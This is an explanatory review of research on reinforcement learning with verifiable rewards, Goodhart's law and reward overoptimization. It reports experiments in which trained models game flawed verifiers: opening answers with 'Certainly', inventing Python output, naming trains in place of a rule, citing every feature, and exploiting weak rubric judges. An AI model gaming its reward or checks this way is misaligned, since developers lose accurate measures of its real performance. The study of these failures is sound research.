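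A model's score may rise after RLVR because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations by comparing models before and after RLVR on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

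The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 points higher before RLVR than after it. In the researchers' own training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

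Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt success rate has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

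Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good answers easier to sample but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. They found that the original model already gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its success rate at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had similarly found in 2024 that reinforcement learning made the right answer more likely to win a majority vote among samples but did not improve pass@k.

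Scores at large k need some caution because false positives accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance per attempt of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, it has a 92% chance of "solving" the problem within 256 attempts. This could favor the original models, because their answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found sound reasoning for most of them. On one set, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. For programming, they trusted the tests, which they thought were nearly impossible to pass by guessing. That is less certain, because many wrong programs pass MBPP's original tests.

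Singh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their loop raised pass@k at every k they tested. They limited the number of solutions kept per problem and restarted from the original model each round, which may have preserved more variety, but they also used different models.

Later papers suggest that RLVR does both. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the original model. (The model can still solve such a problem in a later group of eight.) *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar account, in which forgetting hides the gains on hard problems. The models forget little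 on subjects outside the training set, and pass@k can rise there.

The lost problems are often ones that the original model solved only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on these problems, and recommends that developers report how many of them a model loses.

Outside help can also make hard problems learnable. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability and showed it a teacher's solutions to a small number of them before each round of GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may account for much of that gain, so the result doesn't show that RLVR can do the same without help.

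Researchers agree less about what happens inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of reasoning errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an opposing argument from the ProRL project that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too early for the models to discover anything new. The survey's own view is that RLVR mostly improves what a model already does well, but may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its current ability.

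Even pure sharpening can greatly improve a model's success rate on long tasks, because the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each step right half the time would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to finish a 50-step task once. At 99% per step, it would finish 61% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. Yue and colleagues' tests used fairly short problems and models far smaller than today's best, so they are weak evidence of a limit on what RLVR can achieve in long tasks.

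### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues replaced the verifier's verdicts with random ones. The mathematics scores of some of Alibaba's Qwen models still rose substantially, which makes a rising score harder to interpret. Other model families gained little or nothing.

With random rewards, a right answer is as likely to get a positive weight as a wrong one, so the Qwen models cannot have improved by learning which answers were correct. Shao and colleagues argue that the training procedure strengthened habits the models already had, and that one of Qwen's habits, working through problems in the form of computer code, happened to be useful. GRPO normally limits how far each update can change a token's probability, and they suggest that this limit favors tokens that are already likely.

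Lambert instead argues that the original models had seen the test questions during their first stage of training, so almost any further training could bring out remembered answers. Lambert considers this the only possible explanation, which seems too strong because part of the gain could also come from formatting. Yue and colleagues saw that models often give badly formatted answers before RLVR, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

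These explanations are compatible, and researchers can test each one. Remembered answers should not help on newly written problems, and a gain from formatting should disappear if people grade the answers. A researcher who reports that a new reward improves a Qwen model should also train the same model with random rewards, because only the difference between the two results is evidence that the model learned anything from the new reward.

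### Learning from a model's own verdicts

For tasks with no answer key or checking program, developers can ask the model to grade its own answers and train it on the ones it accepts. This can work if the model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it grades its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 30 wrong, so about 52% of the accepted answers are right. Training on them could bring the model's accuracy closer to 52%. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted answers would still be 40% right, and it would have nothing to learn from. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the accepted answers and all answers, 12 points in the first case, the *generation-verification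 gap*.

A model can also grade its own answers by majority vote, which means sampling many answers to a question and treating the most common one as correct. On the MATH problems, Singh and colleagues' trained model scored 48.8% by majority vote over 64 answers, compared with about 42% for a single answer. Agreement among its answers was therefore evidence that they were right. Zelikman and colleagues had already suggested that majority votes could replace the answer key in STaR.

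A majority vote fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong one, and training on it will make that answer more common. Repeating the loop therefore tends to shrink the gap, because as the model learns to avoid the errors it can detect, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it marks as correct. Running the code or checking the proof with a kernel can still catch these, because the result doesn't depend on how the model rates its answer.

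## Why a proxy and its target come apart under optimisation

Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and choosing a model by its benchmark score all favor whatever scores highest on a proxy. An answer can score highest because it is good, because its score overstates its quality, or both. A short calculation shows how much of a high score to expect from each cause, and when stronger selection makes the chosen answer worse.

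### Proxy equals target plus error

Write an answer's proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's value on the target and X is the proxy's error. Suppose V and X are independent, so the proxy overrates good answers as often as bad ones. Suppose also that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

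The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24. U has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, so the highest proxy score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. V and X vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the selected answer has an average target value of about 2.3. If the developer could select on V directly, that average would be about 3.2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When V and X are normal with mean zero, an answer with proxy score u has an expected target value of

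u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the winner would average 7.2 on the proxy and only 1.4 on the target.

Selecting by proxy score does improve the target, since an answer drawn at random averages zero, and the gain keeps growing as the developer selects from more answers. With standard normal errors, the answer with the highest proxy score out of a million averages 3.4 on the target. The developer can correct the overstatement by halving every proxy score, but this doesn't change which answer ranks first.

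### Errors with heavy tails

In a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. An error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million answers. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x of 1 or more. One answer in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000.

Among 1,000 such answers, the largest error is typically around 40, while the highest target value is still about 3. The answer with the largest error is nearly always selected, and its target value is close to that of an answer drawn at random. The selected answer's target value averages about 0.3 with 100 answers, 0.08 with 1,000 and 0.003 with a million.

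*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses proxies with *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. It proves that, for a broad class of these errors, if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the average target value of answers above a proxy threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the target has no upper limit, the average target value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and shows that the tail of the error determines which one occurs.

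A score for how many times faster a program runs could have heavy-tailed errors, because a program that skips the work and finishes almost instantly might score a million. A pass-or-fail verifier can't make errors that large, because no answer scores above 1. Kwa and colleagues note that capping a reward prevents the catastrophe, but a cap can distort the task when the true value is itself heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

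### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures by their cause.

The calculation with normal errors is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. If developers keep a version of a language model because of its high benchmark score, it will therefore probably do somewhat worse on a fresh test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form to beat, because developers can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting can change the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others, for instance if a judge grades long answers less consistently than short ones.

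*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to answers unlike the ones people used to show that the proxy worked. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model learns to favour length, and a language model trained against it writes answers longer than any in the data, but the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

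In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the target. For example, well-researched answers tend to cite more sources, but a model rewarded for citations can add them without doing more research. Citation counts then stop predicting how well researched an answer is, even if they stay within the usual range.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which people supposedly collected by breeding cobras. A company similarly misleads customers who rely on a benchmark's ranking if it trains its model on imitations of the benchmark's questions to rank higher. A language model can also be the adversary if it works out what a verifier checks and satisfies only that. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so, and warned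 that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### A gain that turns into a loss

With independent normal errors, more selection always helps. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which more selection helps at first and then does harm. A model gives one of three answers to a request. The reward is 0.6 times the answer's quality plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature.

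| Answer | Chance per draw | Quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In random draws, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with quality. Choosing the highest-reward answer from four draws raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because this usually selects A over B. Choosing from 100 draws lowers the average to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that they include C, which has the highest reward and the lowest quality. A developer who tested the reward on a few dozen ordinary answers might not see C.

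### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models. Because people's preferences are expensive to collect, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. With more optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

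They measured optimization by how far it moved the model's answers from those of the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/P₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. P₀(y) is the probability of an answer before optimization, P(y) is its probability afterward, and log is the natural logarithm. D is zero if the probabilities have not changed. For best-of-n, D equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The researchers plotted the gold score against d = √D.

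There is a reason for the square root. The largest of n standard normal values is roughly √(2 log n), so with independent normal errors the target should rise roughly in a straight line with d. In the fitted curves, the first term is this straight line and the second is a loss that the simple calculation doesn't include:

| Method | Gold score | Where it peaks | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
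| Best-of-n | d(a − bd) | d = a/(2b) | a²/(4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |

Here, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the loss grows. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where D is 4 and n is about 147. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per request.

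Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope would be infinite. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so developers could optimize against them further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size.

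Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for a similar change in the gold score. Distance is therefore useful for tracking one method but not for comparing two. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment measures how the scores of two reward models diverge. It leaves out the mistakes people make when they state their preferences, which would add to the problem.

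### Why the gold score falls

The fall means the errors are not both normal and independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to many texts. When a chat model wrote the texts, the scores looked roughly normal. One test on random text was ambiguous. A search for extreme scores found high-scoring texts, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them. Producing the best one just 1% of the time would raise D by about 13, with almost no gain in average reward.

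They suspect that the errors depend on the target. Suppose target values follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on mediocre answers, those with target values between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every answer scoring above 6 is then a mediocre one with a large positive error. However hard the developer selects, the average target value stays below 1. These errors average zero and have light tails, yet they prevent most of the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall itself mainly to extremal Goodhart, which also makes errors depend on the kind of answer.

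Developers often try to prevent the fall by subtracting a penalty proportional to D from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not help at all. In the 1/x² example, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that raised this to one in a thousand would gain about 2 points of average reward at a D of only 0.006, with almost no gain on the target. With normal scores, the same D could raise the average by at most 0.11 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that such low-D exploits always exist when rewards have heavy tails, but not that training will find them.

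### What later experiments added

Some developers train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization.

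Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model helps, but less each time. Gao and colleagues predicted this from their curve. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final score should rise by b·d·log k, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

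Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing among answers with independent normal values, using M comparisons between pairs of answers. If optimization can move the model no further than a KL divergence of K, they prove that the average gain is at most

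σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain. The allowed distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies were trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), which explained about 95 to 99% of the variation. This growth is slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square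 root.

### Which proxies are safe to optimize

These experiments concern particular reward models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be safe however anyone optimizes it. They define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model's probabilities for the next word. Let J₁ be a policy's average reward on the proxy and J₂ its average on the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

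J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such policies exist, the proxy is *unhackable*.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is safe, as long as the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all. It may give two plans the same score when one is better, but it never ranks the worse plan higher.

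That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 point against 0.9, but its true value is lower, at 1 against 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help. Since language models also act partly at random, the result suggests that almost any imperfect reward for them is hackable.

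The result is limited because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move between them. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though that pair is not a practical concern. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They also prove that any finite set of policies that behave differently has an informative proxy that simplifies or refines the true ranking without reversing any pair. A safe proxy can therefore exist when a developer chooses among twenty saved versions of a model, but the benchmark in use may not be one.

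They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar case for limits. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy can improve on the present situation even with little information. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Gao and colleagues' curves also have a useful region before the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need a separate measure of the target to know when to stop.

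### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no extreme scores, but training against it can still make a model worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of answers and a share q of those are wrong, the share of all answers that are right is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises but the share of right answers falls from 40% to 36%.

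In their idealized training, which follows the exact average effect of the reward in tiny steps, correctness falls whenever

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers take a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Whether q grows depends on how the model's weights link different kinds of answers. Let g, h and r be the directions in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows exactly when

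(h − g)·(g − r) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The squared term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted wrong answers affect training more as they become more common. The product of the two differences, called leakage, is positive when changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones. Leakage can also be negative, and q falls if it is negative enough.

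In the simplest case, a model has one answer of each kind and a separate weight for each. The condition then reduces to whether the accepted wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the wrong answer starts out more likely, its share of the accepted answers grows. In a simulation with a more complex model, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were.

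More logging doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier rewards right answers and accepted wrong ones equally. The recorded prompts, answers, verdicts and weight updates would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using this record alone is guaranteed to detect the errors, and that no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also losing right answers. A monitor that also uses information about the task, such as what a correct program must do, can avoid this limit.

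They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier digits were wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. The task made this error unusually easy to learn, so the result doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

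In other runs, the researchers audited some or all of the accepted answers by checking them against the full solution. They used the audits to make wrong answers less likely, and adjusted each correction so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

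## What happens when models train on flawed verifiers

Researchers can measure the damage from a flawed verifier by training a model on its verdicts, then grading the model's answers with a more accurate verifier. In some experiments, models lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, but in another, one model ended below 1% accuracy when correct verdicts would have brought it to 86%.

### Random errors

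In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 of the short Python exercises in MBPP. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. To imitate a faulty verifier, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers to the same exercise.

With correct results, the model's average score on 90 other exercises rose from 49% to 89%. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. Other papers often cite this work as showing that random errors of up to 15% do little harm. The true losses could be larger, because the 95% interval with 20% reversed is from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

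The weights in GRPO explain why the model still learns. Reversing a group flips the sign of every weight, so an answer that should get +1.73 gets −1.73. When 20% of groups are reversed, that answer's average weight is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = +1.04. Training still moves the model in the right direction on average, but the average weight is about 60% of its correct value, and it falls to zero when half the groups are reversed.

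Errors in single answers do more harm, perhaps because they scramble the ranking of answers within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. Tolerance for errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the verdicts on 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed.

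In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the verifier's errors changed each time the model returned to an exercise, so a wrong program that was rewarded once would usually be penalized later. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't cover persistent errors like those of a real set of tests.

### Weak tests on coding tasks

Zhang tested persistent errors directly, using those already in MBPP. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP's extended version. Zhang ran each setup five times and had preregistered the main analysis, recording it before collecting the data.

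The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on tasks kept out of training, the copy trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided beforehand to count any gap under 1.5 points as no meaningful loss. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, also stayed within that margin.

Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without teaching it new ones. The untrained models had written the same wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level from the first steps, and it didn't grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating, so there was no single trick to learn.

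Zhang also scored the final models with tests like the extra ones, which if anything favored the extra tests and so makes the small difference more convincing. However, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones were wrong, so the undeserved reward was probably closer to 4 points than 8. The programs were also short and the models small.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

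Training goes much worse when the verifier rewards a habit that the model can use on every problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. When the verifier's verdicts were correct, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. They then added one fault at a time to the verifier.

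False negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The smaller model, from the Qwen family, learned to answer in Chinese. The larger one, OLMo3-7B, learned to add repetitive English words that kept the language detector from recognizing its answers as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

False positives were more damaging. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. Soon nearly every answer got full reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and progress stopped. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because training had led the models to abandon a sound method and instead write what looked like Python code and invent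 its output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, the average weight GRPO would give answers containing the trigger if the verifier were correct. It is positive when those answers are right more often than the others. Among the many phrases they tried, common ones with a positive value tended to stop progress, while common ones with a negative value caused collapse. Rare phrases with a negative value did little harm because training made them even rarer.

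A verifier's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how much it harms training. In one run, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the model's accuracy leveled off. A verifier that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced a worse final model, probably because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

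These faults were artificial, but ordinary verifiers can have similar ones. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the model reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it couldn't classify a new train.

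To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, keep their colors and other properties, and recheck the same answer. The renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a real rule. GPT-5 nano produced lists on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 on one. Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini's count rose from 0 to 32 and then to more than 80 as it was given more time to reason. Some of the lists looked like rules but mentioned individual cars by name.

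Models not trained with RLVR produced no lists, which Helff and colleagues see as a sign that RLVR causes the behavior. This comparison is weak evidence because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also produced no lists. They got much stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier as the reward and the other with the renaming check.

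In the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the score under the renaming check leveled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true quality of every answer during training. The models, with about 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, so a computer could try every combination and work out exactly which features had decided the outcome.

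One flawed verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this verifier, but its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had determined the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

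A verifier that checked only the decision and ignored the reasons accepted nearly everything from the start, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A verifier that used an outdated policy with one rule missing did no measurable harm. Many of its scores were wrong, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO learns from those comparisons.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. Rewarding over-citation did damage in all ten new runs, but the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and three of the ten results were within two standard errors of zero. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect and ruled out most of them. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

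### Judges and rubrics

A model judge can also reward the same mistake on many different questions. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that read the code without running it, the trained model's best score was 70.4%. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 90.0% with the real tests. With the small judge, the reward kept rising after the true score started to fall. They trained only once with each judge.

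In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question. They compared a weak judge and a strong judge with a panel of three leading models that took no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92% of each.

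Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

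The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They credited answers that met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required statement, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. The proportions of each kind hardly changed during training. The model wrote more answers that exploited weaknesses the judges already had, rather than finding new ones.

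Even with the strong judge, higher rubric scores did not mean better answers overall. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges not shown the rubrics preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. They suspect the rubrics are the cause, because they mostly reward an answer for including things and so encourage long answers with many claims.

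### Why the experiments disagree

Random errors do little harm because they average out, but persistent errors can be harmless too. The errors in Zhang's experiment were persistent and did almost no measurable harm. The harm is better explained by how many tasks reward the same behavior. Each of Zhang's wrong programs passed on one task, while "Certainly" or a long list of citations earned a reward on every task.

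Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this idea with a tiny network of 101,706 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. They start from an idealized case in which training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer the other 60%. If training removes all the rejected answers, the model will be right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, the same proportions as among its accepted answers before training.

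In real training, all the problems share the same network. Suppose the verifier accepts "37" as the answer to 6 × 7. Each time the model writes "37" for that problem, training makes "37" more likely on the other problems too, and each time the verifier rejects "37" on another problem, training makes it less likely on all of them. Li and colleagues let the verifier accept one wrong answer per problem and varied only how many problems shared the same one.

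Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16.0% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer affected the result.

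The analysis also gives an approximate condition for when this sharing amplifies an error. Training tends to make a particular wrong answer more common if the verifier's acceptance rate for that answer exceeds the model's overall pass rate. This acceptance rate covers all the occasions on which the model would write the answer, with more weight on problems whose training affects one another strongly. Because the pass rate normally rises during training, the same error can become more common early on and less common later.

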